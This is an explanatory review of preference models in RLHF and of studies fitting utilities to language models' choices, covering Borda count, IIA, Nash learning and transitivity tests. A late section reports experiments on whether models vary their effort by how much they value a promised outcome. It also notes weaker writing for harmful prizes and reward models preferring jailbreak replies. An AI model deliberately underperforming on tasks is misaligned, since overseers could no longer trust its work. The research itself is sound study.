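Win rates often depart from Bradley–Terry because labellers want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is or which instructions they had. They assume unlimited data, pairs that are all equally likely to appear, and a model that can give each response any score. They prove that Bradley–Terry training under these assumptions ranks responses by Borda count, which is their average win rate against the alternatives. Borda count is named after a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below them.

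At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The predicted number rises with the score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

In the following example, every labeller always picks the response they like better.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of labellers | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 40% of labellers | 0 | 2 | 1 |
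| Average utility | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Bradley–Terry score | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

Response a has the highest average utility and beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. But the reward model ranks b first, because b loses narrowly to a and wins every comparison with c. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which does not always choose an option that beats every other one head to head.

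A better training method could rank a first, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by average utility. If the first group's utility for a were 1.1 instead of 4, every label would stay the same, but b would have the higher average (1.4 against 0.66). A win rate measures how many people prefer a response but not by how much, which is the same problem Alós-Ferrer and colleagues described for a single wavering chooser.

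Borda count uses some information about the strength of preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile across the labellers' individual rankings. A response therefore gains a lot by moving from the middle of someone's ranking to the top, but gains nothing extra for being far better than the runner-up. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. For the rest, knowing about the grants may determine whether they can afford to go. The reward model learns to favour responses that omit this information. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here, but the paper acknowledges that it could also let a small group with extreme preferences decide everything.

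The ranking follows average utility if labellers' deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses, and if small differences in those deviations are possible. This is the independent-noise assumption applied to differences between people. It fails for the Pell Grant response because people disagree about that response much more than about most others.

The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. If a developer draws both responses in each pair independently from a language model, the reward model ranks responses by their win rate against a typical response from that language model. In the table's example, a comes first when c makes up less than a fifth of the language model's responses, and b comes first when c makes up more. Generating extra copies of a poor answer can thus change which of two good answers gets the higher score. Labellers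 can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the first group pretended to prefer c to b, b's win rate would drop to 40 per cent and a would come first.

In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the hidden context is the labelling instructions. Labellers judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and an ordinary reward model trained on both halves has no input that distinguishes them. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 3.7 per cent of cases, compared with 52.4 per cent for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

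They then trained models that estimate a whole distribution of utilities for each response. One version is Thurstone's Case III, which gives every response its own dispersion, and the other doesn't assume a normal curve. Scoring each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution lowered the rate of harmful preferences to 20.3 per cent for the first and 13.4 per cent for the second, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 per cent to about 66. Without this cautious scoring rule, both models had higher rates of harmful preferences than the ordinary model, at 30.5 and 32.1 per cent. The improvement came from marking down disputed responses, so it isn't evidence that these models estimated average utility any better.

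### Features that hide a circle

A real reward model converts a response into a list of features and computes the score from those, so two responses with identical features get identical scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) applies this to the circle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each two times in three.

Suppose a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 1) and c has (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish a from c, so it must predict an even split between them, but labellers pick c two times in three. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three, but it still can't fit the labellers' choices, because their cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08, and any set of scores gives a cycle sum of zero.

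Dong and colleagues split the gap between a reward model's loss and the best possible loss into two parts. The embedding loss is the loss from merging responses that labellers treat differently. The agreement cost is the distance between the win rates that remain visible after merging and the win rates that the scores predict. In the example, merging a with c makes all the visible win rates one half, so the embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison and the agreement cost is zero. With both features and the best scores, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057, so the richer features leave the total unchanged.

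The same pattern appeared in three datasets, Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). Dong and colleagues turned each item into features with a standard text-embedding model and varied the number of dimensions. As the number rose, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make a reward model fit worse.

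That conclusion is doubtful as a claim about the preferences. If each larger set of features contains the smaller one, as the theory assumes, a reward model can always ignore the added features and reproduce its earlier scores, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. Any increase must come from the fitting procedure, such as stopping before the scores reach their best values. In practice, limited data could have a similar effect, but that is ordinary overfitting and would happen even without circles in the preferences. The rise in agreement cost is more informative because it suggests that coarse features had hidden disagreements that no single score can represent.

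### Menus with near-duplicates

So far the labellers have seen only pairs. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how the Luce model can go badly wrong when labellers choose from longer menus. Its example uses three messages, each a guess at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". The last two correspond to the red and blue buses.

A reward model that infers scores from such choices can rank the same responses differently depending on the menu labellers saw. Suppose 60 per cent of people like one kind of response and 40 per cent like another, and everyone picks at random among responses of the kind they like. If the menu has two popular responses and one unpopular one, their shares are 30, 30 and 40 per cent. A reward model that fits these shares scores the unpopular response log(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than each popular one. If labellers had seen one response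 of each kind, the shares would have been 60 and 40 per cent, and the unpopular response would have scored about 0.41 lower than the popular one.

Xu and colleagues work out when the mistake occurs. Let q be the share of popular responses among those the starting model produces, and let k be the number on each menu. Under their simplified two-kind model, training favours the unpopular kind whenever the share of people who like the popular kind is below

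(q − q^k) / (1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k).

For pairs, this threshold is always one half, so the majority's preference prevails. If q is 0.8, the threshold is 0.66 for menus of four responses and 0.78 for menus of ten. A starting model that produces mostly popular responses makes the problem worse, because those responses divide the votes among themselves. DPO fails under the same condition.

They also ran an experiment using the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the labellers, with instructions to prefer an informative answer 70 per cent of the time and a concise one otherwise. When each training menu had one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs. When each menu had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy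 fell below 50 per cent. This happened because the three informative answers split the 70 per cent, leaving each with about 23 per cent, less than the 30 per cent that went to the single short one. The experiment shows that the failure can occur at a realistic scale, but with simulated labellers and deliberately lopsided menus, it doesn't show how common the failure is.

Most RLHF data consist of pairs, and OpenAI's practice of splitting rankings into pairs avoids this error. But Xu and colleagues found that some methods fail even with pairs. One of them, inclusive learning, is meant to make a language model produce each kind of response as often as people prefer it, and treats the probability of a response as its Luce weight. If people prefer one kind of response 60–40, each response of that kind should be 1.5 times as probable as each response of the other kind. But if there are 10 ways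 to write the popular response and 100 ways to write the unpopular one, their total probabilities are in the ratio 15 to 100, and the model gives the popular kind only 13 per cent of the time. Longer answers can usually be worded in more ways, so this method would tend to favour them.

Xu and colleagues left the remedy to later work. One approach is to reweight the Bradley–Terry loss, which Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show can make the resulting ranking respect pairwise majorities. They also examine how near-copies of a response affect the ranking. The reweighted loss is a voting rule rather than an estimate of how labellers choose, so a developer has to defend it on grounds of fairness.

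### Keeping the order when the link is wrong

A common defence of Bradley–Terry is that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) calls this property order consistency and shows that Bradley–Terry has it, as does an ordinary classifier, which can be used instead.

When every pair of responses is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores can rank responses correctly even if the link is not logistic. Suppose each response has a single underlying score, and the probability of choosing it over a rival increases with the difference between their scores. A better response then beats each rival more often than a worse response does, so it wins more comparisons and gets the higher Bradley–Terry score.

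A reward model can rank responses in the wrong order when labellers compare some pairs directly and others only through a third response. The two labellers with the same utilities but different β had pooled log-odds of 1.40 for a gap of 1 and 1.86 for a gap of 2. Suppose response a is better than d by 2, and b is better than d by 1.9. The labellers compare a with d directly, but they compare b with d only indirectly, by comparing each with a response halfway between them in utility. The Bradley–Terry score of a is then 1.86 above that of d, while that of b is about 2.74 above it, because the log-odds for the two small gaps add up to more than the log-odds for the one large gap. The model ranks b above a and still fits the data perfectly, since the compared pairs form no loop.

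In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) raise a different problem, which is that neural networks give nearly identical scores to nearly identical responses. If the score gap for some pair can't exceed 0.01, the lowest possible loss on that pair is 0.688, and giving both responses the same score produces a loss of 0.693. A model can therefore come within 0.005 of the best loss without learning which response is better. Mohri and Zhong prove that for such networks, a low loss alone never guarantees a correct ranking, and they propose requiring a minimum gap that grows with the difference in meaning. Their proof uses a worst case in which all the data come from one hard pair. A wrong order also usually does the least harm when the two responses mean nearly the same thing.

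Ranking responses correctly is not always enough, because the final stage of RLHF weighs score gaps against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Defending a reward model on its ranking alone gives up the logistic curve but still assumes a single score per response and a single increasing function from score gaps to choice probabilities. Repeated labels could refute these assumptions by violating strong stochastic transitivity, for example if response a beat b and b beat c 70 per cent of the time each, but a beat c only 60 per cent of the time.

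### Leaving the link unknown

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, drops the logistic curve from the training method as well. The method estimates the link from the labels while it trains the language model. Different score gaps can fit the same labels if the link changes to compensate, but the gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. With three or more responses per prompt and enough variety in the comparisons, that requirement leaves only the unit of the scores undetermined. Kallus avoids needing to know the unit by fixing in advance how far the trained model may move from the starting one.

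Kallus tested the approach on simulated labels whose link was flatter than the logistic curve for small gaps. DPO got worse as the link departed further from the logistic, while the best of Kallus's three methods beat it throughout. A small experiment with a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, showed a similar pattern, but it used another model's scores as the true reward, and Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively.

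The model still assumes one score per response and the same link for every comparison. Four responses to one prompt are enough to test both assumptions. If a beats b 70 per cent of the time and c beats d 60 per cent of the time, the score gap between a and b must be larger than the gap between c and d. Rearranging that inequality shows that a must beat c at least as often as b beats d. Win rates that break this rule refute the model, whatever the shape of the link.

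Kallus also considers letting the link differ from pair to pair, as long as the better response wins at least half the time. That version has the same limits as Xing's attention model without defaults, which only a cycle of majorities could refute, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) uses only the direction of each preference. Its algorithm makes a small random change to an agent's policy, asks labellers whether the old or the new behaviour is better, takes a majority vote, and moves the policy towards the winner. Zhang and Ying tested it on two simulated robots with artificial labellers. On one, a running robot, a rival method that assumes a logistic link earned an average return of 1,734 when the link was logistic and 1,346 when it was linear, while Sign-SZPO earned 1,589 and 1,542. On the other, the two methods did about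 equally well with the logistic link, and Sign-SZPO did better with the linear one.

This method still assumes that behaviour has a single numerical return and that a higher return wins more often. The vote can mislead if the new policy is usually slightly worse but occasionally far better, because it then loses most single comparisons even when its average return is higher, much as a chooser with lopsided noise usually picks the worse option. Zhang and Ying's theory therefore has labellers compare batches of behaviour, whose averages vary less. Circular majorities (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) between batches with known average returns would refute the assumption, as would a batch that regularly lost to one with a lower average return.

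### Giving up the single score

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) objects that every model with a score and a link function imposes transitivity, which people's preferences may not have. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the score with a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts how often people pick the first. The aim is a language model that no other model beats more than half the time in a game where each submits a response and the one people prefer wins. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game.

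For the circle of two-in-three preferences, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. If labellers instead pick a over b 90 per cent of the time, and b over c and c over a 60 per cent of the time each, the equilibrium gives c two-thirds of the time and a and b one-sixth each. In the table of labellers with different values, it always gives a, which beats both rivals, whereas Bradley–Terry would have favoured b. The Pell Grant problem remains, because the method still counts how many people prefer a response and not how much is at stake for them. If the choice is between mentioning the grant and leaving it out, the equilibrium leaves it out.

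Munos and colleagues tried their algorithm, which trains a language model against a blend of its current and starting versions, on text summarisation. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that a simpler method, in which the model competes with itself, may be unstable. It proposes a more stable version, proves that this version converges, and applies it to language models.

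Dropping the score removes the assumptions of a logistic link and transitivity. The method still assumes that each pair of responses to a prompt has one win rate, regardless of who the labellers are and what else they saw. A researcher could refute this by showing the same pair to two groups of labellers, or beside different alternatives, and finding different win rates. Pairwise win rates alone can't refute it, because the assumption allows them to take any values, including ones that form a cycle. The method can therefore train a language model on preferences that no utility function fits, but it assumes nothing about utility that those preferences could test.

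## Testing utility claims about language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted utilities to the choices of language models. The researchers described 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer with only A or B. The researchers usually ran each prompt ten times with the outcomes in each order, then averaged the results from both orders.

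They then fitted Thurstone's Case III, in which each outcome has its own mean and variance and the noise is independent. With 500 outcomes, the model has 998 free parameters, but there are 124,750 pairs, so the choices could contradict it in many ways. Asking about every pair would have taken too many queries, so an algorithm focused on pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had come up least often.

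The fit predicted the direction of held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Circular choices became rarer, with a probability below 1 per cent in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent with scale. The newest models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, all now have successors.

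The most striking claims in "Utility Engineering" are exchange rates between lives in different countries. The paper fits a curve, a·log(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then finds the numbers at which two countries' curves are equal. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If so, GPT-4o is indifferent between saving ten American lives and saving one Japanese life. This depends only on the order of the utilities, so one could test it directly by giving GPT-4o the choice. It should choose each option about equally often, and should usually prefer saving twenty American lives to saving one Japanese life.

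An even split can hide a preference, though, if the model is also drawn to one answer label. On close pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B, whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into 50 per cent, and they found that the averaged data gave a better fit on held-out choices. But suppose the log-odds favour x by 1, and a pull towards A adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever outcome is labelled A. The model picks x 95 per cent of the time when x is labelled A and 27 per cent when it is labelled B, an average of 61 per cent. Without the pull, it would pick x 73 per cent of the time. If the pull is 10, the average is 50.0 per cent, which looks like indifference.

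### What 94 per cent accuracy leaves open

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the method with seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and subject. Guessing would get half right, so this is strong evidence that a ranking describes most of the choices.

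Accuracy gives almost no information about choice frequencies. Zhou and Ackerman set the temperature to 0, at which a language model gives its most probable answer every time, so each pair could only produce two votes for the same outcome or one vote for each. Mazeika and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, but they also converted the choice probabilities into winners and losers before computing accuracy.

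A ranking can correctly predict which option wins more often in every pair, even when the choice frequencies refute the noise model. In the earlier case, a beats b and b beats c 95 per cent of the time each, but a beats c only 55 per cent of the time. The ranking a, b, c predicts the more frequent winner with 100 per cent accuracy, although no random utility model fits these frequencies.

A ranking can predict a model's choices with high accuracy even when the majorities are circular. Suppose a model's choices among 20 outcomes follow a ranking in every pair except one, in which the lowest-ranked outcome usually beats the highest. The ranking predicts 189 of the 190 pairs correctly, or 99.5 per cent. But the exceptional pair forms a circle with each of the other 18 outcomes, so no utility function fits all 190 pairs.

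Accuracy also depends on how many questions are easy. In three of Zhou and Ackerman's four topics, each outcome combined a group with a number of lives saved, so the rule that saving more lives is better settles many pairs. Accuracy was 98.6 per cent for outcomes about religious groups and 92.1 per cent for policy proposals, which had no such numbers.

### Which frequencies would refute the fit

Suppose a language model chooses a over b and b over c at least half the time. The table shows which stochastic choice models each further finding would refute, provided the finding is too large to be sampling error.

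| Finding | Bradley–Terry or Case V | Thurstonian fit with unequal variances | One ranking, with errors less than half the time | Any mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a beats c less often than the larger of the other two rates | refuted | not refuted | not refuted | not refuted |
| a beats c less often than both of the other rates | refuted | refuted | not refuted | not refuted |
| c beats a more than half the time | refuted | refuted | refuted | not refuted |
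| The triangle inequality fails | refuted | refuted | not refuted | refuted |

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested strong stochastic transitivity, the condition in the first row, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs under four wordings, with the items in each pair presented in both orders. The models were DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B.

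For every three items, they measured how far the rate of choosing the top item over the bottom one fell short of what strong transitivity requires. They compared the average shortfall with that in simulated choices where a single increasing curve of any shape links score differences to choice probabilities. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case, even when they analysed each wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts does not explain it. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

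Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, and that every random utility model satisfies strong transitivity, but they use "random utility model" only for models with independent, identically distributed noise. The fit in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, and unequal variances can violate strong transitivity. In the earlier example with three cities, they produced a violation of 16 percentage points even though there was a single ranking. The test therefore counts against Bradley–Terry and Case V but does not rule out the Thurstonian fit.

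The labels could also cause violations of strong transitivity, even if the model's preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly. According to the published algorithm, each pair of items gets two random letters and keeps them under every wording and in both orders. If a model favours some letters over others, the letters shift each pair's choice rate by a different amount. Drawing new letters for every prompt would remove this effect, but analysing each wording and order separately would not.

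One of their examples would be stronger evidence against the Thurstonian fit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. If those are true majorities, they refute any choice model in which the higher-scoring option wins more than half the time. But 50 items contain 19,600 sets of three, and some will form cycles by chance when the choices are nearly even. If a language model answered each question 80 times, at least 58 answers favoring the same option in each of the three pairs would rule out chance, even after a search through all 1,225 pairs.

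### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model has several rankings and that the one it uses varies from answer to answer. In their mixture model, each answer comes from one of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and its own probability of a random answer. They compared the mixture with a single Bradley–Terry model by how well each predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting. The mixture did at least as well in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. They did not compare it with a single ranking with unequal variances, a more flexible model against which the gains might have been smaller.

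The number of rankings varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the car dilemmas and about three for the jokes. Multiple rankings also appeared on questions with a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking placed Denver 41st among the 50 cities, while two others, which together accounted for 41 per cent of its answers, placed it third. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Finding several rankings is therefore not enough to show that a model has several sets of values.

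Choice data can also refute a mixture of Bradley–Terry models and random answering. Each of these components is equivalent to a mixture of rankings, so the choice probabilities of the whole mixture must satisfy the triangle inequality. Testing this requires accurate estimates of those probabilities, which are easier to obtain from a language model than from a person.

### Reading choice probabilities directly

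A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) it could produce next. At temperature τ, the model picks each token with probability proportional to exp(logit/τ). Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly McFadden's logit model. It is also the Boltzmann rule with a precision of 1/τ, which the experimenter sets.

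With access to the logits, a researcher can compute a choice probability from one prompt, without the thousands of repeated choices that Luce thought necessary. Repeated sampling also works better than with people, because a model that starts fresh each time has no memory of its previous answers. Models that reason before answering are harder to study because each sampled chain of reasoning can lead to different final logits, which makes the overall choice probability an average over many chains.

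Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used these probabilities to test five models answering without reasoning: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since appeared. The study left out Anthropic's Claude because its token probabilities were not available. Each question described two wrongs, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats and an ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans, and asked which was worse. The wrongs violated seven moral principles, including physical care, loyalty and fairness. The questions came in six blocks of differing severity, each presented in two orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities per model, or 60 sets in all.

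In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking predicted the majority choice in every pair. Only 0.24 per cent of all possible patterns of majority choices would pass this test, so the answers were far from random. GPT-5.2 passed in 10 of its 12 sets. But the models chose the higher-ranked option at least 90 per cent of the time in every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.

Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. A model can easily pass the first test and fail this one if it almost always chooses the same option in some pairs but splits its choices nearly evenly in others, as with the rates of 95, 95 and 55 per cent.

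All 13 of those sets also passed the first test. A Thurstonian model can fit a set exactly only if the set passes both tests, so it could fit at most 13 of the 60. The other 47 sets also count against a mixture of Bradley–Terry models as a general account of language models' choices, although Chawla and colleagues tested other language models and let some of them reason first. The tests are strict, though. Because the probabilities contain no sampling error, any violation beyond a small numerical tolerance counts as a failure, and the number of failures doesn't show how far each set was from the nearest allowed one.

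Swapping the order of the two situations changed the ranking or the list of violations for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In its fifth block, Gemini ranked physical care first, followed by sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority and loyalty. After the swap, its ranking almost exactly reversed, with loyalty first and physical care last. If the prompts always list the principles in the same order, a model that always picks the first situation will make perfectly transitive choices, and its ranking will reverse when that order is reversed. Some of the 36 successes may therefore depend little on the moral content.

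Mazeika and colleagues would have averaged the two orders before fitting a model. The 60 separate sets therefore refute a Thurstonian account of the answers a user gets from a particular prompt, but not necessarily a Thurstonian account of the averages over both orders.

### How averaging creates a ranking

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 sets into one. The averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four models ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad. Gemini's average fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 separate sets did.

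If a model's choice probabilities fit a mixture of rankings in every block, their average does too, because any average of such mixtures is itself a mixture of rankings. But the average can also fit when the individual blocks don't, because opposite violations cancel. Suppose a model picks a over b, b over c and a over c with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.55 in one block, and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45 in another. Both blocks violate the triangle inequality, but the three averages are all 0.5, which fits a mixture of rankings perfectly.

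Averaging can also produce a ranking that appears in none of the parts. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9 in one block, which gives the ranking b, a, c, and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 in another, which gives a, c, b. The averages are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.9, which give a, b, c. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the model's separate sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but their results list the ranking from its averages for the fourth block, in both orders.

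Averaging choice probabilities that each fit a ranking can also produce probabilities that fit none. In an example from the same paper, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one case, which fits the ranking A, B, C. In another case they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fits the ranking B, C, A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so the majority choices form a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. A circle in answers pooled across prompts is therefore weak evidence that preferences are circular under any one prompt.

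### A new menu is a new prompt

Within one prompt, IIA holds automatically because the odds between A and B depend only on their two logits. It can fail when the menu changes, because the model recomputes every logit for the new prompt, and the formula doesn't require an option's logit to stay the same.

Buchanan and Foster tested this with twelve models that answered without reasoning. Each prompt described two portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, and asked which one the model preferred. To test IIA, they added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either. They scored the result as 2/(1 + F), where F is the factor by which the odds between the original two changed. The score is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they triple. They also paired each portfolio with an identical copy to see whether the model favoured one label.

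The transitivity column gives the share of three-portfolio tests in which the third choice agreed with the first two. For the last column, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio's value is its expected return minus a penalty for risk. They then estimated how much an increase in value equivalent to one percentage point of return adds to the log-odds.

| Model | Share for the favoured label, identical portfolios | Transitivity | IIA score | Log-odds per unit of value |
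|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | over 99% | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 99% | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 4 31B | over 99% | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 96% | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 96% | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 |
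| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | over 99% | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4o | over 99% | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4o mini | over 99% | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | over 99% | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 |

Every model also favoured a portfolio with more return and less risk over one that was worse on both. With position effects corrected, the models therefore ranked portfolios consistently, but the strength of their preference between two portfolios changed with the menu. The IIA failures refute a Luce model that gives each portfolio the same score in every menu, but not a Thurstonian model fitted to pairs, because that fit implies nothing about larger menus until someone uses it to predict choices from them.

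Some of the failures probably rule out random utility too. If two portfolios are chosen equally often and adding a third triples the odds in favour of one of them, that portfolio's share rises above half as long as the third is chosen less than a third of the time. A model as precise as Gemma 4 31B is unlikely to pick a clearly worse portfolio more often than that, so its choices would probably violate regularity, as people's choices sometimes do when a decoy is added.

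Comparing IIA scores between models is harder, because the scores depend on precision. A change worth one percentage point of return moves the log-odds by 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B, which gives an IIA score of 0.37, and by 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B, which gives a score of 0.98. If we treat each model's average score as a typical change and convert it into return, the third portfolio shifted Gemma's preferences by about 1.8 points and Llama's by about 4. So Gemma had the worst IIA score but was the more stable of the two in terms of value. Knowing the temperature does not prevent this problem, because temperature determines only how logits become probabilities, not how many logits a given gap in value is worth.

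The scores for the Claude and GPT models warrant further caution. Their developers don't reveal the logits, so Buchanan and Foster estimated the odds from repeated answers, 50 for each three-portfolio menu. Sampling error alone would push those IIA scores below 1.

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the method can recover a known utility. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose according to a set penalty for risk, once with a penalty of 0.0001 and once with 0.0045. They then estimated penalties of 0.000087 and 0.00456 from the trained models' choices on new menus. Training also nearly eliminated the bias towards one label, so the bias is avoidable.

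### From stated choices to effort

A fitted utility may also fail to predict anything beyond choices between described outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The two ways of asking for a choice therefore agree to some extent, but a model gives up nothing by naming a painting.

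Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the same utilities affect effort. They asked their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate Chinese passages. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the text won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models then judged which text was better, without seeing the promise.

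The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of untied comparisons, with a 95 per cent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage. Larger gaps in utility did not produce an advantage, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

The models could write better texts when the prompt asked for more effort. Texts written after an added appeal to the models to do their best won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, with a significant improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Texts written when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2 per cent. When the prize was funding for something harmful, the texts won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts written for no prize. So the judges could detect differences in quality, and at least some promised consequences affected the writing.

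These results count against the claim that a model will work harder for outcomes with higher fitted utility. Besides a utility function and a noise model, that claim requires the model to expect that the sponsor will award the prize and that extra effort will improve its chances. A model that treated the competition as fictional could have the fitted utilities and still write equally well for every prize. The results for harmful prizes don't show whether the model was acting on its utilities, because training to avoid helping with harm could lower the quality of the writing without any calculation about the prize. A better test would give the model real control over which outcome occurs and make the preferred outcome harder to obtain.

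Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences found by such methods are not necessarily a safety concern. Their result concerns effort on writing tasks, and they did not test the newest frontier models because of the cost. They cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A biased ranking could therefore matter when people ask a model to recommend or choose something, even if it doesn't affect how hard the model works.
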